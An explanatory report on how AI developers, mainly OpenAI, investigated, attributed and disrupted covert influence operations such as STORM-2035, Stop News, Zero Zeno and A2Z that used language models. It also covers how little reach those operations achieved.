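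By 2026 AI agents were doing much of the sorting. An investigator roughly describes the activity to look for, one set of agents searches for it, and another removes false alarms from the results. Zhang said he might arrive at work to find five cases worth reviewing. Before such tools existed, investigators had to search for an exact phrase or picture. Nimmo estimated that about 99 per cent of the results from a looser search, for anything that resembled a known network, would have been false positives.

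The investigator then looks for other accounts in the same operation. Technical traces can connect them. In May 2024 an outside security team warned OpenAI that a suspected Chinese hacking group was emailing malicious attachments to its employees. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it too (OpenAI, *Influence and cyber operations*, 2024). The number of accounts in a cluster is a poor guide to the size of the operation. Some operations look like a dozen people in a room, each with a ChatGPT account, while others use a single API account to write as hundreds of invented people.

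Investigators next read the prompts and outputs, which raises its own privacy objections. They note the language of the prompts, the time zone, the subjects and anything the users reveal about themselves. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts that asked for English-language posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and worked during Beijing office hours, and accounts posing as Americans published the results. Neither habit would have been strong evidence by itself, because many people in the United States write in Chinese or work at night. But the users had also asked ChatGPT to draft and edit reports, and these suggested that a private technology company was doing the work for provincial government bodies in China.

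OpenAI uses its own models to translate, sort and summarise this material. In 2024 it said the models had cut some steps from days to minutes, although people still had to use judgement throughout. Nimmo later told EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, that AI could do some of his old manual analysis about 100 times faster.

Investigators then search the internet for what the model wrote. An exact match shows that somebody used the text and which social media account posted it. The prompts may not reveal either. When one user asked for six tweets about Ukraine, OpenAI found all six on X, posted within about half a day. Pictures are harder to search for, but OpenAI has a classifier that estimates whether its DALL·E 3 model made an image. Sometimes the published text is only similar to the output, which is weaker evidence than an exact match. OpenAI's *Iranian influence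 nexus* (2025) used the company's models to compare the meaning of two articles and concluded that the published one was very probably a rewrite of the one ChatGPT had produced.

Attribution can stop short of naming a government. OpenAI traced the operation it called Stop News to Russia and thought it looked like the work of a marketing company, but did not name the client. It linked a network that praised Rwanda's ruling party to individuals in Rwanda without naming a sponsor. Before concluding anything, investigators have to test the innocent explanation, which is usually that someone is commenting on their own country for their own reasons. They present the evidence to colleagues and need internal approval. Nimmo said he sometimes gets halfway through a case and drops it because the user has broken no rule. Threat reports give little indication of how often such suspicions are wrong, because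 they include only cases that ended in bans.

After banning the accounts, OpenAI watches for replacements. After it took down the Rwandan network, for example, it banned a second set of accounts that had begun producing similar posts. The company also sends indicators to other companies and sometimes to governments, and it may publish the web domains involved. Sharing indicators can produce further leads. In late 2024 OpenAI told Meta about a group in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT to write flirtatious messages for romance scams. Meta traced the group to a new scam centre, removed far more accounts than OpenAI had flagged, and sent back indicators that helped OpenAI find other centres.

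### Between the email provider and the social network

OpenAI organises its case studies under the headings "actor, behavior, completions", which it adapted from the "actor, behavior, content" framework used by Graphika, a firm that studies social media. The actor is whoever is behind the activity, and behaviour is how they work, including their accounts, tools and methods. Completions are the text and images that a model produces in response to prompts.

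The text that users post isn't always exactly what the model wrote. One account in the 2024 report posted a comment that ChatGPT had written except for an insult about another user's mental capacity. OpenAI checked and found that its model had not produced the insult, so somebody had added it afterwards.

The company also argues that AI developers can observe a stage of an operation that others miss. In the cases it studied, operators usually came to its models after they had obtained internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before they published anything. Email and internet providers are "upstream" of this stage and social networks are "downstream". If one person runs twenty accounts, an email provider may have a record of them being opened and a social network may have their posts, but the AI developer may be the only one of the three with a record of that person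 writing all twenty biographies.

This fairly describes what OpenAI can contribute, but it is weaker as a finding about how operators use AI. OpenAI can observe operators only while they are using its products, which in 2024 mostly produced text and images, so it was always likely to find a lot of drafting. Some of its own cases also fall outside the middle stage. A gambling spam network used its models to research which accounts to follow, which is preparation, and Iranian operators sought tips on getting more engagement for their posts.

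More recent cases also involve office work. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and that these updates revealed details of campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. Such an update can be more useful to an investigator than hundreds of tweets because it may show who gave the orders.

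### STORM-2035

The clearest example of how companies piece an operation together began at Microsoft. Its report *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations*, published on 9 August 2024, exposed four websites that posed as news outlets for American readers. Microsoft called the Iranian network behind them Storm-2035. One of the sites, Nio Thinker, was written for liberals and described Donald Trump as a "raving mad litigiosaur". Another, Savannah Time, presented itself as a conservative local paper in Georgia.

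The sites belonged to a campaign that had been running since at least 2020, with more than a dozen outlets in English, French, Spanish and Arabic. Mandiant, a security firm, had written about one of the four, EvenPolitics, in 2022. That year X, then called Twitter, removed a network of fake accounts that promoted the site. EvenPolitics was still publishing about ten articles a week.

Microsoft found signs in the articles and in the pages' source code that the operators were probably using generative AI to reword stories stolen from American publications. It did not name the AI tools, and it had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media.

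OpenAI now knew what to look for, and within a week it had found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. It announced the ban on 16 August in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024). The accounts had produced articles, typically of 700 to 900 words, for five websites, one more than Microsoft had counted. One user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find that article online, but an ordinary customer would have had little reason to request it.

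The same users had also written short comments in English and Spanish, sometimes by asking ChatGPT to reword other people's posts. OpenAI searched for the comments and found them on a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives, using hashtags such as #DumpTrump and #DumpKamala. They also posted about fashion and beauty, perhaps to seem like real people. Nobody had publicly connected these accounts with the websites before. OpenAI had records of the same group writing for both, while Microsoft could study the sites only from outside.

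OpenAI shared what it knew with other companies, the government and political campaigns. Meta disabled the Instagram account, which had posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the account was connected to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland (*OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation*, 2024).

Meta removed that older network in December 2021, and its *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) lists the network among that month's removals. OpenAI's accounts are inconsistent about the date. One passage in its October 2024 report dates the campaign to 2021, but another says Meta disrupted it in December 2022, as does OpenAI's separate web page about the case, *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024). Meta published its list in January 2022, which may explain the mistake. The October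 report also dates OpenAI's own takedown to late August, although the company had announced it in mid-August.

Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) counted eight Facebook and 126 Instagram accounts in the network, and about 77,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators posed as people in England and Scotland, tried to contact policymakers, and organised their posts around hashtags for Scottish independence, which they sometimes misspelled. Meta traced the activity to people in Iran, including some who had taught English as a foreign language.

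The evidence connecting the 2021 network to the 2024 one is mainly Meta's statement, since Axios reported no details of what supported it. A later case is consistent with the connection. In February 2025, OpenAI described five more ChatGPT accounts that had written for sites and X accounts linked to Iranian operations. Some of the users wrote propaganda only occasionally and more often wanted help designing materials for teaching English and Spanish. Many innocent teachers also use ChatGPT for this, so the overlap is suggestive at most. One of the five accounts had written for both a STORM-2035 website and the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation that earlier reports had treated as separate.

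The name also helped investigators at other companies. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes how the company removed another network after Google analysts shared information about part of it. Meta found links between that network and the activity that Microsoft and OpenAI had exposed the previous August.

### Who noticed first

OpenAI's October 2024 report included eight cases of influence or deception and stated how each investigation had begun.

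| Case | What the accounts did | First lead |
|---|---|---|
| Russian "troll" hoax | Argued with people on X, then faked an error message to look like a Russian bot | Public reporting |
| Stop News | Wrote for false news sites aimed at Britain and West Africa | Meta's threat report |
| STORM-2035 | Wrote for false news sites and fake American accounts | Microsoft's report |
| Rwandan election network | Praised Rwanda's ruling party | Research by Clemson University |
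| A2Z | Praised Azerbaijan and commented on politics in many countries | Internal investigation |
| Bet Bot | Sent gambling links | Internal investigation |
| Corrupt Comment | Attacked the Russian opposition's Anti-Corruption Foundation | Internal investigation |
| Tort Report | Drafted complaints against independent Vietnamese media | Internal investigation |

Four cases began with outside reporting and four with OpenAI's own work. The report also covered three hacking cases, which all started with outside tips, so outsiders provided seven of the eleven leads.

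OpenAI depended on outsiders for election cases more than an even split suggests. Outsiders supplied the leads for STORM-2035 and the Rwandan network, the two cases most concerned with elections. They supplied three of the five leads that remain after excluding the hoax, the gambling spam and the complaints about Vietnamese media, which were not influence operations in the usual sense.

Outside researchers can often see where a text was published, which a chat log doesn't show. A log may contain dozens of partisan articles, but someone has to look at the web to notice that they are appearing in a fake Savannah newspaper. According to Axios, Nimmo said that OpenAI had found the STORM-2035 accounts with its own tools, some of them new since May, but only after Microsoft reported on the operation. Without Microsoft's work, OpenAI might still have found the accounts eventually, but they would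 probably have stayed open longer in the last months before the US election. The risk of such delays grows when other companies do less of this work, and the Sun Journal reported that researchers valued Nimmo's reports partly because X and others were pulling back.

The internal cases are evidence that OpenAI could also find operations on its own. It labelled A2Z, Bet Bot and Corrupt Comment as previously unreported. All three used its API, whereas Stop News, STORM-2035 and the Rwandan network used ChatGPT. Nimmo has said that a large API operation produces a large signal, and OpenAI may have been better at spotting automation than a few people typing. Eight cases are too few to settle this, especially as Corrupt Comment was small and the report covered only a sample of the more than 20 operations OpenAI had disrupted that year.

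### What investigators can't see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said that a "meaningful share" of threat activity fell into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating texts, modifying code or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context. For example, a China-origin network asked for lists of common Tibetan names. OpenAI had seen operators use such lists to name fake accounts, but a novelist might want one too. The company therefore judges patterns of behaviour over time instead of single exchanges. An operation has to use the product for a while before a pattern exists, and a customer who translates one article a week may never produce one.

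A user's apparent location can also be unreliable. OpenAI described one user it banned in 2025 as "possibly using a VPN", a service that routes traffic through another place, to reach ChatGPT from China. Language and working hours can help, but they don't always separate one country from another. The same report covers a group of Korean-speaking hackers whose activity fitted the Korean peninsula's time zone, which North and South Korea share, and overlapped with a security firm's findings about North Korea. OpenAI, which blocks access from North Korea, said it could not independently attribute the activity to that country.

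Some operators aren't OpenAI's direct customers. Bet Bot, for example, used OpenAI's models through a start-up based in Israel. A business like that holds its own customer records, such as who signed up and who paid, so the AI developer may need its cooperation to identify an operator. The report did not name the start-up or say whether the start-up knew what its customer was doing.

Once a user takes text out of the product, OpenAI depends on what it can find in public. It suspected that some Stop News comments had appeared on Facebook and Instagram, but couldn't check because Meta had already removed the accounts. Bet Bot's prompts included what looked like replies from real people, which suggested that private conversations had taken place on X, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that its customer had sent the messages. It also didn't know whether anyone had filed the complaints that Tort Report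 drafted, though it could see that the videos and posts they targeted were still online.

It is even harder for an AI company to trace what happens to a plan than to a post. In 2025 OpenAI banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The user never asked for help building the system, and OpenAI could not find out whether anyone had built it.

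An operation may also do much of its work without AI. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian campaign in Latin America that had set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) recounts that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seems to have been their own research, done in good faith and without ChatGPT.

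## Which operations did the companies expose, and what had they used AI for?

Most of the public detail about how covert influence operations used language models in 2024 comes from two OpenAI reports, published in May and October. They describe people using ChatGPT and the API to write comments, translate articles and fix small pieces of code. Few of the operations wrote about an election, and OpenAI did not expressly tie any that did to a government.

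### The five operations in the May report

Outside investigators already knew of four of the five operations that OpenAI described in May 2024. Only Bad Grammar was new.

| Operation | Origin | Intended audience | Where the AI-written text appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Russia, Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states, the US | Telegram |
| Doppelganger | Russia | Europe and North America | X, 9GAG, Facebook, its own websites |
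| Spamouflage | China | Chinese people abroad and critics of the government | X, Medium, Blogspot and other forums |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Readers of English and French worldwide | Its own website |
| Zero Zeno | Israel | Canada, the US, Israel, then India | Instagram, Facebook, X, its own websites |

The operators of Bad Grammar, a Russian operation, first had a model debug code that seemed designed to post on Telegram automatically. They then asked for short replies to particular Telegram posts, and at least a dozen accounts published the replies. Replies in Russian typically accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption. For replies in English, the operators asked for the voices of invented Americans from both sides of politics. These characters often used the news of the day to argue that the United States should not support Ukraine, and two of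 them sometimes disagreed under the same post. One of the channels the operators replied to most often posed as a conservative American veteran, but Meta had already traced it to Iran.

Doppelganger, which the United States has linked to the Kremlin according to KQED, was better organised. OpenAI found four groups of accounts that worked in different ways, as separate teams in one organisation might. One wrote comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG. Another translated Russian articles into English and French for a Doppelganger website and wrote short posts to advertise them. A third wrote and corrected articles for a French site, and the fourth turned a German site's articles into Facebook posts. The models refused the operators' requests for cartoons of European politicians.

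OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, so the operators of the commenting accounts used an intermediary that helped Russians get around this restriction. OpenAI cut off the intermediary's API access. The operators took care to hide their location, but their posting was careless. One account posted an AI-written comment about Ukraine with a video about Gaza in 9GAG's section on motor vehicles.

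Spamouflage used the models for research as well as writing. Its operators asked for summaries of posts by critics of the Chinese government, and for advice on analysing social media. They also had a model fix page-design code for revealscum.com, a website that called Chinese people abroad traitors for criticising the government and published their personal information. The site was probably the most threatening thing in the report, but the models had not written its text. Operators used the models to write articles accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. One operator also asked about camera lenses, and another got help with what looked like a test for Communist Party members.

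The International Union of Virtual Media used the models more narrowly. Its staff wrote and proofread articles with them, usually the day before publication. The articles praised Iran and attacked Israel and the United States. Staff also used the models to generate website tags just before an article went online, probably automatically. The tags on one article included the model's reply to the request for tags.

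STOIC, a political campaign firm in Israel, ran the operation that OpenAI named Zero Zeno. The firm used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, mostly about the war in Gaza and relations between Muslims and Jews. Four websites that posed as activist groups carried some of this material. In Canada the operation warned about "radical Islamists", in the US it attacked Qatari investment, and in Hebrew it praised Israel's Histadrut trade union organisation. Its operators also asked the models for personal information about Israelis who had commented on the Histadrut, but the models refused. The same fake account might post about Canada one day and India the next.

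None of the five operations relied on AI alone. Many Spamouflage accounts posted more text in unidiomatic English and Chinese, apparently written by hand, than text from OpenAI's models, and continued to do so after they started using AI.

### The networks that wrote about elections

By October, OpenAI had counted four networks that year with at least some election content.

| Network | What it wrote about elections | Origin, according to OpenAI |
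|---|---|---|
| Rwandan network | Praise for the ruling party before the July vote; nothing else | Individuals in Rwanda |
| STORM-2035 | The US presidential race, among other subjects | Iran, as Microsoft and Meta had reported |
| Zero Zeno | Comments on India's election, which OpenAI stopped within 24 hours | A company in Israel |
| A2Z | The European Parliament election in France, among many other subjects | The United States, perhaps a commercial operator |

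The total depends on what counts as election content. Bad Grammar posed as Americans arguing about immigration and aid to Ukraine during an election year, but OpenAI did not include the operation in the total.

#### Rwanda

At the end of May 2024, several media outlets published Forbidden Stories' *Rwanda Classified*, an investigation that included evidence about the suspicious death of the Rwandan journalist John Williams Ntwali. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina noticed the Rwandan network when its accounts flooded discussions of the investigation on X. Some posts defended President Paul Kagame or tried to discredit the reporters, while others changed the subject to matters such as Rwanda's ties with sports clubs.

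Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024) reported in *Old Despots, New Tricks* that the Clemson team had identified at least 464 accounts, which had produced more than 650,000 messages since January. Some accounts had posted the propaganda along with the instructions for generating it, which helped the researchers find other accounts. Morgan Wack said in an article carried by allAfrica (2024) that ChatGPT was one of the tools involved.

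Kagame had won more than 98 per cent of the vote in 2017, and nobody expected him to lose on 15 July. Wack thought someone would probably use the posts as evidence that the president was popular and the election legitimate. An operation like this can be useful to its organisers even if it changes no votes, so testing whether AI swung an election can't show whether the operation worked.

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts it had found in early July. Their users had generated batches of comments with hashtags such as #ToraKagame24, mostly in English but also in French and Kinyarwanda. Some of the X accounts that posted these comments did so hundreds of times an hour. OpenAI estimated that the AI-written tweets numbered at least in the thousands, a small part of what Clemson had counted. It also described the activity as exclusively about the election, whereas Wack found that the wider network's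 most common subject was the conflict in eastern Congo. OpenAI's description may be right for the accounts it banned, but they seem to have been part of a larger campaign.

#### What counts as state-linked

An operation is state-linked if evidence ties it to a government or its agents. Coming from a particular country is not enough. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) attributed the network only to "individuals in Rwanda". Clemson's Media Forensics Hub described it as aligned with the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front, which could mean that party workers, a contractor or loyal volunteers ran it. VOA, reporting Clemson's findings, wrote that Kagame's government had launched the campaign, but gave no new evidence for this firmer attribution.

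OpenAI correctly identified the company STOIC but did not name a client. Six days later, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC $2 million to influence Democratic members of the US Congress, as Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024) recounts. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied it. According to a reprint of the Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the Times confirmed the connection with four current and former ministry members and with documents. The operation used hundreds of fake accounts to urge lawmakers, especially Black Democrats, to keep funding Israel's military, and ChatGPT wrote many of the posts.

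FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, added technical evidence of STOIC's role. It found five connected websites whose public source code mentioned the firm's internet domain, according to Michigan Public. One site rated American universities as "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students.

The Times evidence is good reason to call the American campaign state-linked, but it does not show who wanted comments against India's ruling party or praise for an Israeli trade union organisation. A firm can work for a government and private clients at the same time, so each campaign needs its own attribution.

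OpenAI also did not identify who was behind A2Z. The network often praised Azerbaijan's government and defended its human rights record, but it covered so many unrelated subjects that OpenAI thought it might be a commercial service. OpenAI relied on other companies' findings that STORM-2035 came from Iran, and it did not name an Iranian agency.

### Stop News and Corrupt Comment

The October report also described operations that had little or nothing to do with elections. The people behind Stop News used ChatGPT to write for websites that posed as news outlets in Britain and Africa. They also used it to write advertising for businesses around St Petersburg, including the welcome page of a renovation company's website and replies to customer reviews. OpenAI therefore thought a marketing company was probably running the operation. It saw no sign that the renovation company was involved.

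Much of the news was harmless. One of the British sites carried only news, sport and culture, while another mixed these with attacks on Ukraine and on Britain's support for it. In French, the operators wrote about African music and occasionally accused France of mismanaging the Olympic Games. They illustrated many articles and tweets with brightly coloured DALL·E pictures, often in a cartoon style. OpenAI thought the pictures were meant to attract attention, since they did not seem designed to pass as photographs of real events.

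OpenAI put the operation in category three on the Breakout Scale, higher than any of the five operations in its May report, because real organisations seemed to be cooperating with it. A Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association had web pages announcing "information partnerships" with the fake news outlets. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to category two. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers had shown that the partnerships were probably fictional. Somebody had used technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the pages without the administrators' knowledge.

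The original rating was a reasonable reading of the web pages, but OpenAI had not confirmed with the organisations that the partnerships existed, and it acknowledged at the time that it did not know how they had come about. The correction is relevant to other cases because public investigators often have to judge an operation's reach from material that the operation may have planted.

According to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, VIGINUM concluded that a web marketing company had "likely" run the sites as a subcontractor for African Initiative, a Russian news agency. VIGINUM suspected that the sites published so much about cinema, sport and music to attract links from other media.

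The EU, France and Britain published a joint report on the agency African Initiative's activities on 12 June 2025, according to *African initiative* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Euronews (2025) reports that some of the people who run the agency have connections to Russian intelligence services and others are former members of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI had correctly guessed that a marketing company was doing the work. Eight months later, investigators with other sources connected that company to an organisation with ties to the Russian state.

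The same operation was using ChatGPT again in 2025, now mainly for text. Its operators pasted in long Russian articles, asked for video scripts, had the scripts translated into French and then asked for descriptions and hashtags to help people find the videos. They sometimes split a script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt to match each one, apparently to use with another company's model. Many of the finished videos showed an artificial newsreader praising Russia's role in Africa.

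Corrupt Comment was much smaller. Someone used the API to write English comments attacking the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Fake accounts on X posted them under messages, many in Russian, from the foundation's senior figures. OpenAI saw no sign that the operator had given those messages to a model first. The comments just reworded the claim that the foundation's finances or leadership were suspect. The target suggests a Russian interest, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a country or government.

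### What the operators wanted from the models

Some operators wanted AI to improve their text, while others wanted it to produce more, which was easiest with short comments. Goldstein and colleagues had warned that varied wording would make networks harder to catch. The Rwandan accounts partly confirmed this, since Wack found that they rarely copied text word for word. But OpenAI noticed that there are only so many ways to make one point in a short post, so an investigator who reads enough variations can recognise the resemblance. The operators also lost some of the benefit of varied wording by posting the same tweet from many accounts.

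Operators used AI to produce long articles and translations for readers they would otherwise have had trouble reaching. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, probably in China, that asked ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles critical of the United States into Spanish and expand them. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador then published the results, often on the same day. The operators may have paid for publication, since at least one site labelled its article as sponsored and an operator had asked for help translating what looked like receipts from a news organisation.

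Operators also used the models to invent people. STOIC's staff could specify an age, a gender and a place and receive a biography for a social media account. Several of STOIC's accounts used the same artificial face, and sometimes two accounts with that face replied to the same post.

An operation with enough fake characters could make them talk to each other. In April 2024, a Spamouflage account on X criticised Cai Xia, a dissident who had taught at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School, and ten replies appeared underneath. OpenAI's models had generated the whole conversation, and no real person joined in. The replies were meant to make the first post look popular, which is a different use of AI from writing propaganda for readers.

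Most requests for code were for small repairs, like the one to Bad Grammar's posting software. Some tasks were even more ordinary, such as changing double quotation marks to single ones in a list. The AI's help saved time, but an operator could have managed without it.

The most revealing requests were for internal paperwork. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on Sneer Review, an operation of likely Chinese origin that wrote comments on subjects from a Taiwanese board game to the closure of the US foreign aid agency. An operator had ChatGPT draft a performance review. It described how the team had set up the operation, which platforms it targeted and how staff maintained the accounts, beginning with instructions to log in and check that each one was active. OpenAI found that the network's public behaviour closely matched this description. That match is stronger evidence than the review itself,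 because staff might exaggerate in a performance review. One user also said they worked for China's Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for that.

The operations had used AI for nearly everything on Goldstein and colleagues' 2023 list of likely uses, including producing text more cheaply, improving grammar, varying wording and inventing people. The main exception was persuading people privately, one at a time. OpenAI saw the Bad Grammar operation generate what looked like private messages, but the person it was messaging seemed to be a cryptocurrency scammer.

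### What the other companies published

Meta and Microsoft also reported on AI in influence operations in 2024. Meta could examine accounts and posts on its own platforms, while Microsoft, in its August report on STORM-2035, could only infer the use of AI from the finished websites. In its May threat report, Meta found that several operations had used AI to create text, images and video, but that this had not reduced its ability to disrupt them, according to *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China*. In its August report, Meta exposed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of the operation that OpenAI would later call Stop News.

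OpenAI could also provide evidence from the requests that operators made to its models. The companies all described familiar operations that had added AI to their existing methods. But their reports are not independent samples of what propagandists were doing, because their evidence overlaps. Meta and OpenAI both took action against STOIC, and both had earlier public research on it to work from.

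Early in 2024, Microsoft proposed standard categories for the ways hackers use language models, which OpenAI adopted for the hacking cases in its October report. The report had no equivalent categories for influence operations, which makes it harder to compare how often operators used AI for each task.

*Propagandists are using AI too* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2024) described OpenAI's May report as the company's first disclosure that propagandists had misused its products. OpenAI later claimed to have been the first AI research lab to publish reports on the misuse it disrupted, counting from early 2024, when it wrote about state-affiliated hackers. Anthropic's review of the 2024 elections gave a total for its warnings and bans but did not describe any operations. In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed "recent threat reports" from Google and Anthropic.

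The public record for 2024 therefore covers OpenAI's customers much more fully than people who used other models, and it can't show which model propagandists preferred. Forbidden Stories reported that an account Clemson had identified as part of the Rwandan network later posted pictures made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. It found the pictures on X, where outsiders can see an image but not the prompt that produced it.

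### Later reports and an operation for hire

OpenAI had counted four election networks in October 2024. It disrupted a fifth in November but did not describe it publicly until the following February. The network supported Ghana's vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, in the presidential election of 7 December and attacked his opponent, the former president John Mahama. OpenAI linked it to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI did not say who had hired DigitSol, and the network's support for the sitting vice-president does not show that his government did.

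The operation presented itself as a youth initiative called Empowering Ghana, although its website gave a street address in Australia. The operators used ChatGPT to write the site's articles, many of the operation's social media posts and the comments under them. They might ask for thirty comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, then post all thirty from a single account.

An operation around Germany's 2025 election looked more like the foreign interference people had feared in 2024. OpenAI named it Helgoland Bite, and it appeared to come from Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT to write German posts for X and for a Telegram channel they presented as an independent local news service. Their X account supported the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. They also asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including contact details,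 and for translations of messages that were apparently about payments and when to post.

A German-language website in the Pravda network, which VIGINUM had connected to a Moscow-linked operation, regularly copied the Telegram channel's posts word for word. The copying is evidence of a link between the channel and the operation, but it is weaker evidence than payment or direction would be.

In the same report, OpenAI traced thousands of comments about Philippine politics to a marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc. The operation began with an analysis of posts about President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos. The company then used ChatGPT to suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to ten words on each theme, most of them praising Marcos or mocking Vice-President Sara Duterte. It also used ChatGPT to write a sales pitch for the operation that included statistics. OpenAI again named the contractor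 but did not say that the president or his government was the client.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a more automated version of the same business. An operator sold political influence to clients in several countries and managed more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political views. The operator used Claude to write the accounts' replies in the appropriate languages, draft prompts for image generators and evaluate the resulting images. Claude was also used to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

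Anthropic had not seen AI used for that last task before. The operation it exposed resembled A2Z, which had already used a model to analyse other people's posts and draft replies, but it left more of the daily decisions to software rather than staff. Its accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, and the operator seemed to prefer a steady supply of moderate political opinions to a single popular post. This could make the accounts hard to recognise, since people tend to look for extreme views when they suspect a fake.

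Anthropic thought the clients' messages were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a connection. As the tools improve, investigators can infer less from the quality of the work. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which focuses on hacking, Anthropic said that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation.

By 2026 operators were also asking for help with plans that went beyond social media. The Record reported that one ChatGPT user had worked on proposals for Rybar, a Russian pro-war media project, to interfere covertly in African politics. One proposal described what looked like an election interference team that would build local networks and organise large events as well as work online. The most ambitious proposal had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

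## Did the bans reduce the operations' reach?

In October 2024, four weeks before the US election, OpenAI reported that no election-related influence operation had gone viral or built a lasting audience through its models. It gave a Category Two rating on the Breakout Scale to all four networks that had written about elections. In May, OpenAI had found no sign that its services had meaningfully increased the audiences of the first five operations.

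The bans probably reduced how much at least one operation could publish, but the operations already had small audiences. The evidence suggests this was mostly because they were bad at their work. Other possible explanations are that social media platforms removed their accounts, or that OpenAI caught only the ineffective operations.

### Audiences were small before the bans

| Network | Signs of reach that OpenAI found | OpenAI's rating |
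|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035 | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts, and no sign that anyone shared the articles | Low end of Category Two |
| Rwandan network | No post with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, but hashtags sometimes among Rwanda's top ten trends | "Potentially" Category Two |
| A2Z | Usually fewer than ten engagements per post on X, and occasional replies from real people | Top end of Category Two |
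| Zero Zeno | Comments on India's election that ran for less than 24 hours | Category Two |

These ratings are based on text that the operators had obtained from OpenAI's models before they lost access. Closing a ChatGPT account can only prevent later posts and the audience they would have found, because earlier posts keep the likes they already have. This matters most for Zero Zeno's comments on India, since nobody can know how they would have performed after a month. However, the same operation had been posting about Gaza and Canada for longer, and its rating for those posts was no higher than two.

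The operations' low reach is also hard to attribute to removals by the platforms. X suspended accounts that STORM-2035 was using, but OpenAI noted that the posts it examined had attracted little or no engagement before the suspensions. Meta removed Stop News from Facebook and Instagram, where the operation had 2,100 followers in total. Platforms can also limit a post's reach without removing it, by ranking it low or hiding it as spam, but an AI company can't see whether they did.

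Much of the operations' work was poor. Most of the X accounts in Corrupt Comment had no followers, and they often answered Russian posts in English. Bet Bot, the gambling spam network, named one of its fake people "KobeBryantJohnson", and its accounts followed each other to raise their follower counts. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) called most of the operations in the May report "feckless". The Royal Thai Army's 0.26 reactions per tweet suggest that operations had been failing in this way for years before they had language models.

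The possibility that OpenAI saw only the weak operations is harder to rule out. An operation with a few good writers, real contacts among journalists and an occasional need for a translation would leave little trace in the company's records. The 2024 cases don't show how many such operations existed, because OpenAI could report only the ones it found.

### A2Z

The A2Z network is the closest case to an experiment, because it relied heavily on OpenAI's models, lost access to all of them at once, and OpenAI then watched what the network's accounts did. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes an operator who used the API to write biographies for invented people, analyse other users' posts, and draft and proofread replies in at least eleven languages. The network probably had hundreds of accounts on X and Facebook. They praised Azerbaijan, promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to invest,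 and discussed cryptocurrencies. One account posed as an American liberal, while some French-speaking accounts supported the far-right National Rally.

OpenAI sampled about 150 of the accounts, some of which had paid for X's blue check mark. The most popular one sampled on X had 222 followers, while typical accounts had between the mid-teens and the low twenties. Posts on X usually drew single-digit engagement. On Facebook, the most successful post got 36 reactions, and most got five or fewer. Pictures in the style of 1930s posters did no better.

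Real people sometimes replied to A2Z's accounts. In one Turkish thread, two people argued about Atatürk with an account that used a model to write its replies. Another person answered a fake Trump supporter's complaint about the justice system by using the account's own phrasing against it. Because of these conversations, OpenAI placed A2Z at the top of Category Two and saw a risk that it would reach Category Three.

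OpenAI banned the operator in early June, shortly before the European Parliament election, and shared information with other companies. The social media accounts it had identified then stopped posting and remained inactive throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some resumed posting in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-written, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

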